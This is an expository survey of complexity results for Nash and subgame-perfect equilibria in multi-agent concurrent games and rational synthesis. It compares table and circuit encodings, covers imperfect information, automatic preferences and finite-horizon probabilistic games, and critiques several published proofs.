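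The clause agents never choose anything, and the two papers represent such agents differently. The table of Bouyer and colleagues lists only legal moves, so an agent with a single legal action adds no rows, and a formula with 20 variables and 80 clauses needs only about 80 rows. Rajasekaran and Vardi require every agent to have at least two actions in every state, which gives the same game $2^{81}$ rows per state. Writing down that table takes longer than solving the formula by trying all $2^{20}$ truth assignments.

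Rajasekaran and Vardi call this the model gap, because the upper bound holds for general concurrent systems while the lower bound holds only for systems in which one agent moves at a time. They argue that combining such bounds leads to incorrect completeness statements. Here the criticism goes too far. Bouyer and colleagues state their encoding explicitly, and turn-based systems with small tables are valid inputs, so the problem as they define it is NP-complete. The only mistake would be to conclude from this that the problem stays NP-hard when every agent has a choice in every state.

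The NP-hardness also has little to do with strategy. One agent has to find a path that satisfies many goals, as in the PSPACE-hardness proof for DFA goals, and no other agent can influence the run.

### Checking a profile

Verification runs all the transducers in parallel, as in the previous section, but tracks the state of the system instead of a goal automaton. Unfolding a circuit makes the graph larger, but the exponents add, as with succinct goals, so its size stays at most singly exponential. A node can still be named with polynomially many bits, and the problem is in PSPACE for both tables and circuits.

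For circuits, the hardness proof uses one agent. The system's state is again a configuration of a Turing machine with $n$ cells, but the machine is now deterministic. The agent's transducer keeps a copy of the configuration and outputs the machine's next move, which the system carries out. The agent is in $W$, and its goal is to reach an accepting configuration, so the profile is an equilibrium exactly if the machine accepts. The agent has no opponents, and since it must reach its goal, the algorithm never considers a deviation. Rajasekaran and Vardi conclude that the hardness comes mainly from reasoning about circuits.

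For tables, the paper's hardness proof uses $n$ agents, one for each tape cell, as in its proof for DFA goals. The state of the system records the position of the Turing machine's head, and the agent at that position chooses the machine's move. All agents share the goal of reaching the state "accept". The table is small only because the system is turn-based, so only one agent's action matters in each state. The paper gives no hardness proof for tables that list all joint actions.

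### How many agents fit in a table

A reduction has to write down its output in polynomial time. If the problem it starts from has length $n$ and the system has $k$ agents, the table has at least $2^k$ rows, so $2^k$ must be polynomial in $n$, and $k$ can be at most a constant times $\log n$. Rajasekaran and Vardi conclude only that $k$ can be at most polylogarithmic in $n$. That bound is too weak, because with $(\log n)^2$ agents the table would already have $n^{\log n}$ rows, which exceeds every polynomial.

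The proof with one agent per cell therefore fails. A tape of 1,024 cells would need 1,024 agents and a table with at least $2^{1024}$ rows. With ten agents the table is small, but each agent must store about 102 cells, so its transducer has at least $2^{102}$ states. A fixed number of agents does not work either, because then the combined transducers have polynomial size and verification takes polynomial time. Rajasekaran and Vardi call the lack of a reduction with a slowly growing number of agents a major open issue in the literature.

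Verification with full tables almost certainly cannot be proved PSPACE-hard. An input of length $n$ has at most $\log n$ agents, and storing the current state of each transducer takes at most $\log n$ bits, so the search needs only about $(\log n)^2$ bits of memory. If the problem were PSPACE-hard under reductions that use logarithmic memory, every problem in PSPACE could be solved with memory polynomial in $\log n$, which contradicts the space hierarchy theorem. PSPACE-hardness under polynomial-time reductions would again give every problem in PSPACE a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

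The bound of $(\log n)^2$ is tight. For example, ten agents that can each hold one of 1,024 tape contents can together store a tape of 100 binary cells, and $100 = (\log_2 1024)^2$. In general, $\log n$ agents can each hold a block of about $\log n$ cells, while the system's state records whose block contains the head and the position on a read-only input. A fixed machine has a constant number of possible moves, so each agent needs only a constant number of actions and the full table stays polynomial in size. One more agent is given a strategy that sends the run to a sink. It can deviate to make the machine's nondeterministic choices, and it gains exactly if the machine can accept, so the strategies form an equilibrium exactly if the machine cannot accept. Nondeterministic space of order $(\log n)^2$ is closed under complement, so verification with full tables is complete for that class.

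### Whether the remaining cost is strategic

Verification with circuits is already hard with one agent, so its hardness does not come from conflict between agents. For realizability, we can test whether conflict is the source by requiring every agent to reach its goal, so that no deviation is profitable. The algorithm then only has to find a path through pairs, each consisting of a state and the set of agents who have not yet reached their goals. With a table, each pair takes logarithmically many bits, so the problem is in NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with logarithmic memory. With a circuit, each pair takes polynomially many bits, so the problem is in PSPACE. Both bounds are tight because finding a path is already this hard for one agent.

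| Realizability | All agents must succeed | Any $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| Table | NL-complete | PTIME-complete |
| Circuit | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

A loser who might deviate raises the complexity whether the system is given as a table or as a circuit, provided that NL differs from PTIME and PSPACE from EXPTIME. This increase is strategic, but it comes from a game between two opposed sides. It already occurs with two agents, one of whom has nothing to gain. Replacing the table with a circuit adds an exponential even when nobody has a reason to deviate.

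### The case for circuits and against it

Rajasekaran and Vardi argue that circuits should replace tables in equilibrium analysis. Researchers had avoided large tables by restricting systems, for example to iterated Boolean games, turn-based games or bounded-channel automata. Rajasekaran and Vardi did so again in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025), whose model bounds concurrency by a number $b$. With circuits, the upper and lower bounds apply to the same model, and the number of agents can grow without making the input exponentially long.

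Circuits also resemble practical systems more closely than tables do. Tools such as PRISM-games and MCMAS accept small programs that compute the transitions. Most real systems have simple transition rules, so these tools often perform much better than bounds based on full tables suggest.

Circuits cannot make every system's description short because, as Bouyer and colleagues noted in 2015, there are so many possible transition functions that any encoding needs a very long description for some of them. With 100 states, 20 agents and two actions per agent, some systems need almost 700 million bits, whatever the encoding. Circuits still help because the systems people build are not arbitrary.

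Rajasekaran and Vardi concede that their proofs with one or two agents might look like another model gap. They answer that one can add any polynomial number of useless agents, whose actions the circuit ignores, and that each lengthens the input only a little. This is formally correct, but we learn nothing about interaction from agents without influence. The same padding works for tables if only logarithmically many agents are added. For a game with a thousand positions, ten useless agents with two actions each make the table 1,024 times longer, which is still polynomial. PTIME-completeness for tables therefore also holds with a growing number of agents.

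A more serious problem is that moving from tables to circuits compresses both the set of states and the set of joint actions. Circuits were introduced because joint actions multiply with the number of agents, but the hardness proofs rely on an exponentially large set of states and need only one or two agents.

An older result by Bouyer and colleagues covers systems whose states are listed but whose transitions are short Boolean formulas over the agents' actions. They proved that finding an equilibrium with chosen winners is PSPACE-hard for reachability goals in this encoding, and their proof does need many agents. The proof starts from a formula such as "for all $x_1$ there is an $x_2$ such that all clauses hold", with $p$ variables in total. The $2p+1$ agents are Eve and, for each variable $x_k$, $A_k$ and $B_k$.

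1. If everyone follows the profile, the run goes straight to a state where Eve succeeds. All other agents want to reach another state, $w$.
2. An agent that deviates can instead lead the run through a setting of all the variables. The deviator sets the variables with "for all", and Eve sets those with "there is".
3. The transitions are such that $A_k$ can cause the run to continue alone only if $x_k$ is true, and $B_k$ only if $x_k$ is false. The history therefore clears one agent of each pair.
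4. The deviator then picks a clause, and Eve has to name a literal in it. If she names $x_k$, agent $B_k$ decides whether the run reaches $w$. If she names $\neg x_k$, agent $A_k$ decides.

If the literal is true, the agent who decides cannot be the deviator, so it follows the profile and keeps the run away from $w$. If the literal is false, that agent may be the deviator and can go to $w$. So an equilibrium in which Eve succeeds exists if and only if the formula is true.

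The suspects here can form $2^p$ sets, which a full table would have ruled out. If strategies could depend on the actions, the other agents would know who deviated, and the problem would be in P$^{\text{NP}}$. Polynomially many calls to an NP solver would determine what to delete for each loser, and one more would find the run. Unless PSPACE equals P$^{\text{NP}}$, the additional difficulty is strategic and comes from having many agents and not knowing which one deviated. The proofs with one and two agents cannot capture this difficulty.

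### Strategic ability in succinct systems

The two-agent proofs for realizability concern what one side can enforce. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses such abilities directly, with formulas like "Agent 1 can keep the run out of $R$ forever". Van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge studied ATL for systems written in a compact programming language long before the circuit-based model was introduced. Checking an ATL formula takes polynomial time if the system is given as a table, and is EXPTIME-complete if it is given as such a program. For one-step abilities, which concern only the next state, the complexity rises from PTIME to PSPACE-complete. The jump from PTIME to EXPTIME for equilibria therefore matches an earlier result for abilities.

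*The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to agents with imperfect information. Each agent observes only part of the state and must choose the same action in any two states that look the same to it. Strategies are memoryless, so they depend only on the current observation. In the succinct systems, Boolean formulas describe the transitions.

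| Question | System listed | System succinct |
|---|---|---|
| ATL, perfect information | PTIME | EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL, imperfect information | P$^{\text{NP}}$-complete | P$^{\text{NEXP}}$-complete |
| Strategy logic with knowledge | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |

NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP, and P$^{\text{NEXP}}$ contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve by calling a solver for NEXP problems. AEXP(poly) allows exponential time with polynomially many switches between "there is" and "for all" guesses. P$^{\text{NEXP}}$ and AEXP(poly) are both contained in EXPSPACE, so these problems are also in 2EXPTIME.

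In the proof for strategy logic, the problem is hard because of the size of the strategies. The reduction starts from formulas that quantify over Boolean functions, such as "there is a function $f$ such that for all $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the clauses hold". Each function and each variable has its own agent. In the first step, the variable agents reveal their values. In the second, each function agent sees exactly the variables on which its function depends and outputs a bit. If it sees 20 variables, its strategy has an entry for each of $2^{20}$ observations, so choosing a strategy means choosing a function. The game ends after two steps, and the system is deterministic.

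ATL differs because its formulas can state that a coalition cannot achieve something, and can use that statement within a larger formula. An algorithm evaluates the parts of the formula one after another, guessing exponentially large strategies for each, which is why the problem is complete for P$^{\text{NEXP}}$. Huang, Chen and Su had earlier claimed that it was NEXP-complete, but He et al. found errors in both halves of the proof. The hardness argument used a formula about a single step, and checking such formulas is only PSPACE-complete. Their algorithm switched between the two kinds of guess polynomially often, which an NEXP algorithm cannot do.

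The PSPACE bound for a single step holds when a coalition only has to succeed from the actual current state, because then only one action per agent matters. If the same strategy must succeed from every state that some member considers possible, there can be exponentially many such states, and the agents' responses to different observations matter again. Even the one-step problem then becomes P$^{\text{NEXP}}$-complete.

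Strategy logic can also express that a profile is a Nash equilibrium, so the AEXP(poly) bound applies to the existence of equilibria in memoryless strategies under imperfect information. Reachability goals allow a much simpler procedure, which guesses the strategy tables and then checks every possible deviation by a losing agent. It therefore switches only once, from existential to universal guessing. With perfect information, the universal guessing is unnecessary. Once the other agents' tables are fixed, finding a profitable deviation is a path search in an exponentially large graph, so the problem is in NEXP.

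## When the system must succeed in every equilibrium

In cooperative rational synthesis, agents follow the strategies the designer suggests as long as nobody gains by deviating. Kupferman and colleagues object that there may be no way to communicate a suggestion, and that rational agents may settle on a different equilibrium that serves them just as well. In the non-cooperative form they propose, the designer chooses only the system's strategy. The system's goal must then hold in every profile that contains this strategy and in which no other agent can gain by deviating. In this section, "equilibrium" means such a profile.

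A strategy that wins against a hostile environment also succeeds in every equilibrium, because the system's goal then holds on every run. The non-cooperative form is easier to satisfy because the goal need not hold on runs that no equilibrium produces.

### One game, two answers

In the running example, Agent 0 controls $p$ and wants both variables to be on at some step, while Agent 1 controls $q$ and wants $q$ on and $p$ off at some step. There is an equilibrium in which both succeed, so the answer to the cooperative question is "yes" whichever agent we treat as the system.

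If Agent 1 is the system, the answer to the non-cooperative question is "no". Suppose Agent 1 fixes a strategy that switches $q$ on after some history. Agent 0 can produce such a history, switch $p$ on at the first step with $q$ on, and keep it on. Agent 0 has met its goal and has no reason to deviate, but there is never a step with $q$ on and $p$ off, so Agent 1 fails. If Agent 1's strategy never switches $q$ on, Agent 1 also fails.

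If Agent 0 is the system, the answer is "yes". Agent 0 can use the two-state transducer that keeps $p$ on until $q$ has been on once and then keeps $p$ off. Agent 1 can succeed against this strategy by keeping $q$ on for two steps, so Agent 1 succeeds in every equilibrium. To succeed, Agent 1 needs a step with $q$ on and $p$ off, and it can only get one by first switching $q$ on while $p$ is on, which meets Agent 0's goal. The simpler strategy "always $p$" does not work. Agent 1 cannot succeed against it, so Agent 1 loses nothing by keeping $q$ off forever, and then Agent 0 fails.

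The two questions can also have different answers because agents are indifferent. In an example by Kupferman and colleagues, the system wants $p$, $r$ and $t$ each to be true at some step, but controls only $t$. One agent is content with either $p$ or $q$, and another with either $r$ or $s$. The system succeeds if they choose $p$ and $r$, but it cannot make them do so.

*The Complexity of Rational Synthesis* (Condurache, Filiot and colleagues, 2016) shows that we can get the wrong answer if we turn the non-cooperative problem into a two-player game in which the system must ensure that its goal holds on every run that comes from an equilibrium. This is because whether a run comes from an equilibrium can depend on what Agent 0 would have done on other runs. In the running example, the run with $p$ always on and $q$ always off comes from an equilibrium if Agent 0 plays "always $p$", but not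 if it uses the two-state transducer, which produces the same run when $q$ stays off.

### How the third exponential came and went

In strategy logic, the non-cooperative problem for LTL goals $\varphi_0, \dots, \varphi_n$ is the formula

$$\exists y_0\,\forall y_1 \dots \forall y_n\,\exists z_1 \dots \exists z_n \Big( \varphi_0(y) \vee \bigvee_{i=1}^{n} \big( \varphi_i(y_{-i}, z_i) \wedge \neg\varphi_i(y) \big) \Big).$$

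In words, the system has a strategy such that, whatever the others do, either the system's goal holds or some agent $i$ misses its goal and could meet it by switching to $z_i$. The formula switches twice between "there exists" and "for all", so the general method for strategy logic takes triply exponential time. In 2016 Kupferman and colleagues counted only one switch and stated a 2EXPTIME bound. Kupferman and Shenwald, in *The Complexity of LTL Rational Synthesis* (2022), point out that the 2016 algorithm runs in 3EXPTIME and give a different one that runs in 2EXPTIME.

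Their algorithm for turn-based games removes the last switch by writing the deviations into the tree that represents the system's strategy. A run on which the system's goal fails comes from an equilibrium exactly when no losing agent passes a point from which it could force its own success, whatever the remaining agents do. If there is no such point, the others can punish every deviation. To rule out a bad run, it is therefore enough to label the tree with one losing agent and that agent's winning strategy from some point on. The algorithm then needs only one switch, because it looks for a labelled tree in which every branch either satisfies the system's goal or is ruled out by its label.

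The automaton that tests the branches splits into copies instead of guessing, and it is singly exponential in the size of the goals. Converting it into a nondeterministic automaton adds another exponential, but only to the part that comes from the goals, because all copies at the same node of the tree are in the same game state. The running time is therefore polynomial in the size of the game graph and doubly exponential in the size of the goals.

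When agents move simultaneously, the published construction can give a wrong answer. In the previous section's example, the run goes to $c$ if Agents 0 and 1 both stay. Otherwise Agent 2 sends it to $a$, which Agent 0 wants, or to $b$, which Agent 1 wants. Suppose we add a system that controls nothing and wants the run to avoid $c$. No equilibrium ends in $c$, because Agent 2 cannot tell who deviated and so cannot punish both, and the correct answer is "yes". The construction answers "no" because it requires a loser who can succeed whatever the others do, and neither Agent 0 nor Agent 1 can.

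In iterated Boolean games the states reveal the actions, so the problem does not arise. In general, one can repair the proof with the suspect game. The deviating side in that game needs only strategies that depend on the history and the remaining suspects, so the tree can include these strategies as labels, and the 2EXPTIME bound still holds.

### What each goal contributes

Since the algorithm handles the graph and the goals separately, Kupferman and Shenwald can bound how the running time grows with each part of the input while the others stay fixed. For the cooperative problem, the running time is polynomial in the graph, exponential in the system's goal and doubly exponential in the other agents' goals. For the non-cooperative problem, it is doubly exponential in every goal. Their lower bounds hold even for two players who take turns.

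The other agent's goal makes even the cooperative problem 2EXPTIME-hard. The proof reduces from two-player games with an LTL goal $\psi$ on a fixed graph, which are 2EXPTIME-hard to solve. The reduction makes two copies of the graph and lets the agent choose one at the start. The system only wants the run to be in copy 1, while the agent wants the run to be in copy 2 and to violate $\psi$. An equilibrium in which the system succeeds exists exactly if the system can enforce $\psi$ in copy 2, because then the agent gains nothing by going there. The hardness comes entirely from the game in copy 2, although the equilibrium run never enters that copy.

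For the non-cooperative problem, the reduction changes the agent's goal to "copy 1 and $\psi$, or copy 2 and not $\psi$". If the system can enforce $\psi$, the agent can succeed only in copy 1, where the system succeeds too. If it cannot, the agent can violate $\psi$ in copy 2, giving an equilibrium in which the system fails. The problem is also 2EXPTIME-hard in the system's own goal, because if the agent's goal is "true", every profile is an equilibrium and the system must win against everything the agent could do.

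The proof of the remaining lower bound, that the cooperative problem is EXPTIME-hard in the system's goal alone, is faulty. The system writes the computation of an alternating Turing machine with a short tape, and the agent chooses the moves in universal states. The system's goal is a correct computation that accepts, and the agent's goal is for the rejecting state to appear. But the system has to write a correct computation only on the primary trace. If the agent deviates, the system can write blanks forever, so the rejecting state never appears. An equilibrium in which the system succeeds therefore exists whenever a single branch of the computation accepts, even if the machine rejects.

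The exact complexity in the system's goal is lower, namely PSPACE-complete when the graph and the agent's goal are fixed. An algorithm can determine in constant time where the system can punish the agent, then search in polynomial space for a run that satisfies the system's goal. The problem is PSPACE-hard because LTL satisfiability is a special case. The corrected complexities are as follows.

| LTL goals | In the game graph | In the system's goal | In another agent's goal |
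|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile environment | PTIME | 2EXPTIME-complete | – |
| Some equilibrium | PTIME | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Every equilibrium | PTIME | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

A goal takes a lot of computation to handle if a player has to enforce or prevent it against an opponent. In the cooperative problem, the system only has to succeed in some equilibrium, so its goal only has to hold on one run where everyone cooperates. When the system must succeed in every equilibrium, its goal becomes as hard to handle as synthesis against a hostile environment, although the complexity class of the whole problem stays the same.

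Kupferman and Shenwald also study a mixed problem, in which the designer can suggest strategies to some agents but not to others. It has the same bounds as the non-cooperative problem. The journal version, *The Complexity of LTL Rational Synthesis* (2024), adds hostile agents.

### Many agents with simple goals

With LTL goals, the complexity of translating the formulas hides any complexity that comes from having many agents. Condurache and colleagues therefore studied turn-based games in which each goal is a condition on the states that the run visits.

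| Goals | Some equilibrium, any number of agents | Some equilibrium, fixed number | Every equilibrium, any number of agents | Every equilibrium, fixed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, reachability, co-Büchi | NP-complete | PTIME | PSPACE-complete | PTIME |
| Büchi | PTIME | PTIME | PSPACE-complete | PTIME |
| Parity | NP-complete | in UP ∩ coUP | in EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard | in PSPACE, NP-hard and coNP-hard |
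| Muller | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | in EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-complete |

In 2016 they showed that, for parity goals and a fixed number of agents, finding one equilibrium is in UP ∩ coUP and at least as hard as solving a parity game. Kalai reported a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games in November 2026, which lowers the upper bound to PTIME when combined with the reduction from parity games described earlier. The algorithm does not help in deciding whether the system succeeds in every equilibrium, which is NP-hard with three players and coNP-hard with four.

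The Büchi row shows most clearly how much harder the problem becomes when the system must succeed in every equilibrium. Solving the two-player games and finding one equilibrium are both easy, but ensuring success in all equilibria is PSPACE-complete. The hardness proof uses a formula such as "there is an $x_1$ such that for all $x_2$ all clauses hold". The system sets the "there is" variables, and an agent $B$ sets the "for all" variables. Each value of each variable also has its own agent. When the run passes through a value, that value's agent can end the game in a state where everybody wins. If no agent does this, $B$ picks a clause at the end and the system names one of its literals. Everybody then wins except the system and the agent for that literal.

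If the literal is true, the run has passed through that agent's value. The agent could have ended the game there and won, so this outcome is not an equilibrium. If the literal is false, the agent had no such option, and the outcome is an equilibrium in which the system loses. The system can therefore solve the synthesis problem if and only if the formula is true. It loses on every run that reaches the clauses, and its strategy is a solution only because it gives some agent a reason to deviate from each of these runs.

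### Without empty threats

Subgame perfection rules out empty threats, which can change the answer to the non-cooperative question. Suppose Agent 1 can stop the game or continue, and if it continues, Agent 2 chooses between $x$ and $y$. Both agents want $x$, and so does the system, which controls nothing. If Agent 2 plans to choose $y$, Agent 1 gains nothing by continuing, so stopping is a Nash equilibrium in which everybody fails, and the answer is "no". If the agents' responses must be subgame-perfect, Agent 2 has to choose $x$ when its turn comes, so Agent 1 continues and the answer is "yes".

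Subgame perfection leaves fewer equilibria in which the system must succeed, but it does not make a suitable strategy easier to find. *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and ω-regular Objectives* (Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for turn-based games with parity goals that takes time doubly exponential in the number of agents and singly exponential in the number of states and priorities. The problem is PSPACE-hard. For a fixed number of agents, it is in EXPTIME and is both NP-hard and coNP-hard for parity goals, and it is in PTIME for reachability goals.

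The algorithm solves a game with two provers and a challenger, like the one for preference automata in the section on verification, but with different roles. The first prover chooses the system's moves. The challenger proposes the other agents' moves and predicts who will win, trying to show that the system can fail in an equilibrium. The second prover may reject a proposal and deviate on behalf of the agent concerned, and the challenger must then make a new prediction. The first prover again must not see who deviated, and removing this hidden information causes an exponential blowup.

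Bruyère and colleagues compare their doubly exponential bound with the triply exponential bound that strategy logic gives for LTL goals. But translating LTL goals into parity automata makes the number of states doubly exponential, so their theorem alone also gives a triply exponential bound for LTL.

### Undecidable with two players

As in the section on verification, an agent's preferences can be given by an automaton that reads two runs side by side and accepts if the agent prefers the second. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* studies rational synthesis for games with such preferences. The input includes a run, and the system must achieve a result it prefers to that run. Deciding whether it can do so in some equilibrium is PSPACE-complete. Whether it has a strategy that does so in every equilibrium is undecidable, even when the system faces only one agent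 and the two take turns.

The proof uses an infinite version of Post's correspondence problem. Each letter of an alphabet has a left word and a right word, and the question is whether there is an infinite sequence of letters whose left words, joined in order, spell the same infinite word as its right words. For example, if $x$ has left word 0 and right word 01, and $y$ has left word 10 and right word 0, the sequence $xyxy\dots$ spells 010010… on both sides. No algorithm can answer this question for every alphabet.

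In the game, the system names letters $a_1, a_2, \dots$ one at a time. After each letter, the agent can let the system continue or can leave on the left or on the right. If it leaves on the left after $a_i$, the run passes through the left word of $a_i$ and the system then spells an infinite word $u_i$. On the right, the run passes through the right word and the system spells $v_i$. The system's strategy thus fixes one sequence of letters and all the words $u_i$ and $v_i$. The agent has these preferences:

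- It prefers leaving on the left after $a_1$ to never leaving.
- It prefers leaving on the left after $a_i$ to doing so after $a_{i+1}$, but only if $u_i$ is the left word of $a_{i+1}$ followed by $u_{i+1}$.
- It prefers leaving on the right after $a_1$ to leaving on the left after $a_1$, but only if both branches spell the same word.
- It prefers leaving on the right after $a_{i+1}$ to doing so after $a_i$, but only if $v_i$ is the right word of $a_{i+1}$ followed by $v_{i+1}$.

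An automaton can check each of these conditions because the two words it compares are offset by at most a fixed number of steps. If all the conditions hold, the agent can improve on every run by moving towards $a_1$ on the left, crossing over, and then leaving later and later on the right, so there is no equilibrium. If any condition fails, some run has no better alternative, and that run is an equilibrium. The conditions can all hold together if and only if some sequence of letters spells the same word on both sides.

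In this game no result satisfies the system, so the system can solve the synthesis problem only by leaving the agent without any equilibrium. The problem remains undecidable even if we require that an equilibrium exist. To show this, we can give the agent an exit at the start that satisfies the system, where the agent has no preference between this exit and any other run. Taking the exit is then always an equilibrium, and the system has a solution exactly if it can leave the rest of the game without an equilibrium.

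Such a construction is not possible for goals that a run either meets or misses. With those goals, whether an agent would deviate depends only on whether each of the two runs meets the agent's goal, and a tree automaton can check this branch by branch. Here the agent compares two branches letter by letter. Because the game requires a better alternative to every run, it links infinitely many branches into one chain, which can encode an undecidable problem. The paper suggests looking for decidable cases among preferences that depend only on which of finitely many classes each run belongs to.

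The preferences alone do not cause the undecidability. If the input fixes the system's strategy as a transducer, checking whether the system succeeds in some equilibrium, or in every equilibrium, is PSPACE-complete. The input can also be a nondeterministic machine that allows a whole set of strategies. The complexity then depends on how the two quantifiers combine:

| Strategies of the system | Equilibria in which it must succeed | Complexity |
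|---|---|---|
| some | some | PSPACE-complete |
| all that the machine allows | every | PSPACE-complete |
| some | every | undecidable |
| all that the machine allows | some | undecidable |

When both quantifiers are of the same kind, an algorithm can search for a strategy and an equilibrium together, or for a counterexample containing both. When the quantifiers differ, it has to find a single strategy tree and then compare all its branches with one another.

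### When no equilibrium is left

One weakness of requiring success in every equilibrium is that a system passes trivially if no equilibrium exists. Brice calls this the "temptation of chaos" in his doctoral thesis *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2024–2025). He supports assuming that agents are rational, because a self-driving car that had to be safe even if all other drivers conspired against it could never be driven. His criticism concerns the case where the agents have no rational response.

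For an example, take two agents who want the highest possible long-run average payoff. At $a$, Agent 1 can end the game with payoff 1 for both or move to $b$. At $b$, Agent 2 can end it with payoff 2 for both or move back to $a$. If nobody ever ends the game, Agent 1 gets 0 and Agent 2 gets 3. This game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium:

- If Agent 1 planned to stop ending the game from some point on, Agent 2 would never end it either, and Agent 1 would do better to end it.
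- If Agent 1 planned to end the game at some later visit to $a$, Agent 2 would end it before then. Agent 1 would therefore do better to wait at every earlier visit, so it could not plan to end the game at two different visits.

If we add a system that controls nothing and always receives 0, the game still has no subgame-perfect equilibrium. The claim that the system receives more than 1 in every such equilibrium is therefore vacuously true.

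Brice instead requires the system to succeed against all responses that are as rational as possible. In an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. Brice takes the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which a subgame-perfect $\varepsilon$-equilibrium exists, and the system must succeed in every such equilibrium. In the example, this $\varepsilon$ is 1, and the system can guarantee only payoffs below 0. For games with long-run averages, checking whether a given strategy succeeds in this sense is P$^{\text{NP}}$-complete, compared with coNP-complete under the ordinary definition.

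Turn-based games whose goals are either met or missed always have a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the two definitions agree there. With simultaneous moves, an equilibrium may not exist. If the environment contains two agents with variables $r$ and $s$, and one wants the variables to be equal at the first step while the other wants them to differ, there is no equilibrium. Every strategy of the system is then a solution under the 2016 definition, even if the system's goal is "false". Brice's relaxation would be very strict here, because the system would again face a hostile environment. An agent can gain at most 1, by going from failure to success, so the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is 1 and every profile counts as rational.

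Kupferman and Shenwald instead accept a strategy only if it leaves at least one equilibrium. They note that even then, the agents may not find an equilibrium by repeatedly adapting to one another.

A system with unlimited memory can also leave an agent with no rational response. Brice describes a game in which an agent can wait as long as it likes before moving on, and the system then rewards it more the longer it has waited. Waiting forever is the agent's worst option, but it can improve any plan to move on by waiting one step longer, so it has no best response. A system with finite memory cannot distinguish arbitrarily long waits, and Brice shows that for discounted payoffs a rational response to such a system always exists. Brice leaves open whether non-cooperative synthesis is decidable for long-run averages, with or without a limit on the system's memory.

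## Randomized strategies with a fixed number of steps

Nearly all the systems discussed so far have been deterministic, so each profile produced a single run. In *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, whose journal version appeared in May 2026, both the system and the strategies can be random. The system draws each next state from a probability distribution that depends on the current state and the agents' actions. A strategy maps each history of states to a distribution over the agent's actions. A run stops after $F$ states.

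Each agent $i$ has a reachability goal $G_i$ and wants to maximise the probability that the run visits it, so agents no longer divide into winners and losers. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its probability of reaching its goal by changing only its own strategy.

The step limit $F$ is written in binary, so a run can be exponentially longer than the input. For example, twenty digits are enough for a limit of about a million steps. At most $b$ agents choose an action in any one state, where $b$ is fixed, which keeps the transition table small. Transducers still move deterministically between their own states, but they output distributions over actions, with a fixed number of bits for each probability.

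### Why an equilibrium always exists

Backward induction constructs an equilibrium from the end of the run. When no moves are left, each agent's probability of success is 0 or 1. One move earlier, the agents face a one-shot game with known payoffs, and by Nash's theorem every finite game has an equilibrium in randomized actions. The procedure picks such an equilibrium, records the resulting probabilities as the values of that state, and moves back another step. The strategies depend only on the current state and the number of steps left. They need not track who has already succeeded, because an agent that has succeeded is indifferent between its actions.

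Bouyer, Markey and Stan (2014), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Terminal-Reward Games*, describe a game in which the step limit matters. In each round a runner hides or runs home, while a shooter with one bullet shoots or waits. The runner wins by running while the shooter waits, or by hiding while the shooter shoots. The shooter wins by shooting while the runner runs. If the runner hides and the shooter waits, they play another round. Suppose the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 if nobody ever wins. With one round left, the runner's payoffs are:

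| | Shoot | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | 1 | 0 |
| Run | −1 | 1 |

In equilibrium, the runner runs with probability 1/3, the shooter shoots with probability 1/3, and the runner's expected payoff is 1/3. Replacing the 0 in the table with 1/3 gives the game with two rounds left. With $n$ rounds left, both probabilities are $1/(n+2)$ and the runner's expected payoff is $n/(n+2)$.

Without a limit on the number of steps, there is no equilibrium. By running with a tiny probability in each round, the runner can get a payoff as close to 1 as it likes, so in an equilibrium it would have to get exactly 1. But if it ever runs with positive probability, the shooter can wait for that round and shoot. If it never runs, the shooter can wait forever and get 0 instead of −1.

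With a step limit, whether any equilibrium exists is a trivial question, which is why Rajasekaran and Vardi study verification. Whether an equilibrium with particular payoffs exists is not trivial. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that a game can have equilibria but none that gives an agent the probability it requires. This question is decidable, because there are finitely many histories and an algorithm can write the equilibrium condition as polynomial inequalities in the unknown probabilities. Some games in which three agents move at once have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, which no transducer in the input format can represent.

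### Two kinds of equilibrium to check

In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the Nash condition must hold after every possible history, for the steps that remain. This rules out empty threats, such as the one in the previous section's example, where Agent 1 stops the game only because Agent 2 plans to choose $y$, which neither wants. Rajasekaran and Vardi prove that verification is in PSPACE for subgame-perfect equilibria and EXPTIME-complete for Nash equilibria. Although every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, the stronger condition is therefore easier to check, unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME.

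### Searching for one bad decision

The algorithm for subgame-perfect equilibria works on a graph whose nodes consist of a system state, a joint state of the transducers and a step number. With 100 system states, ten four-state transducers and a limit of $2^{20}$ steps, the name of a node takes 47 bits. To refute a profile, the algorithm does the following:

1. Guess an agent $i$, an action $a$, and a node that some history reaches without visiting $G_i$.
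2. Compute the probability that $i$ reaches its goal from this node if everybody follows the profile.
3. Compute the same probability if $i$ plays $a$ at this node and then returns to the profile.
4. Reject the profile if the deviation gives the higher probability.

To check whether a profile is subgame-perfect, it is enough to consider changes to a single decision. If the profile is not subgame-perfect, some agent's strategy is not optimal at some node. Take such a node with the largest step number. The agent's strategy is optimal at every later node, so only the decision at this node can be wrong. A random choice between actions is never better than the best of those actions, so the corrected decision can be deterministic.

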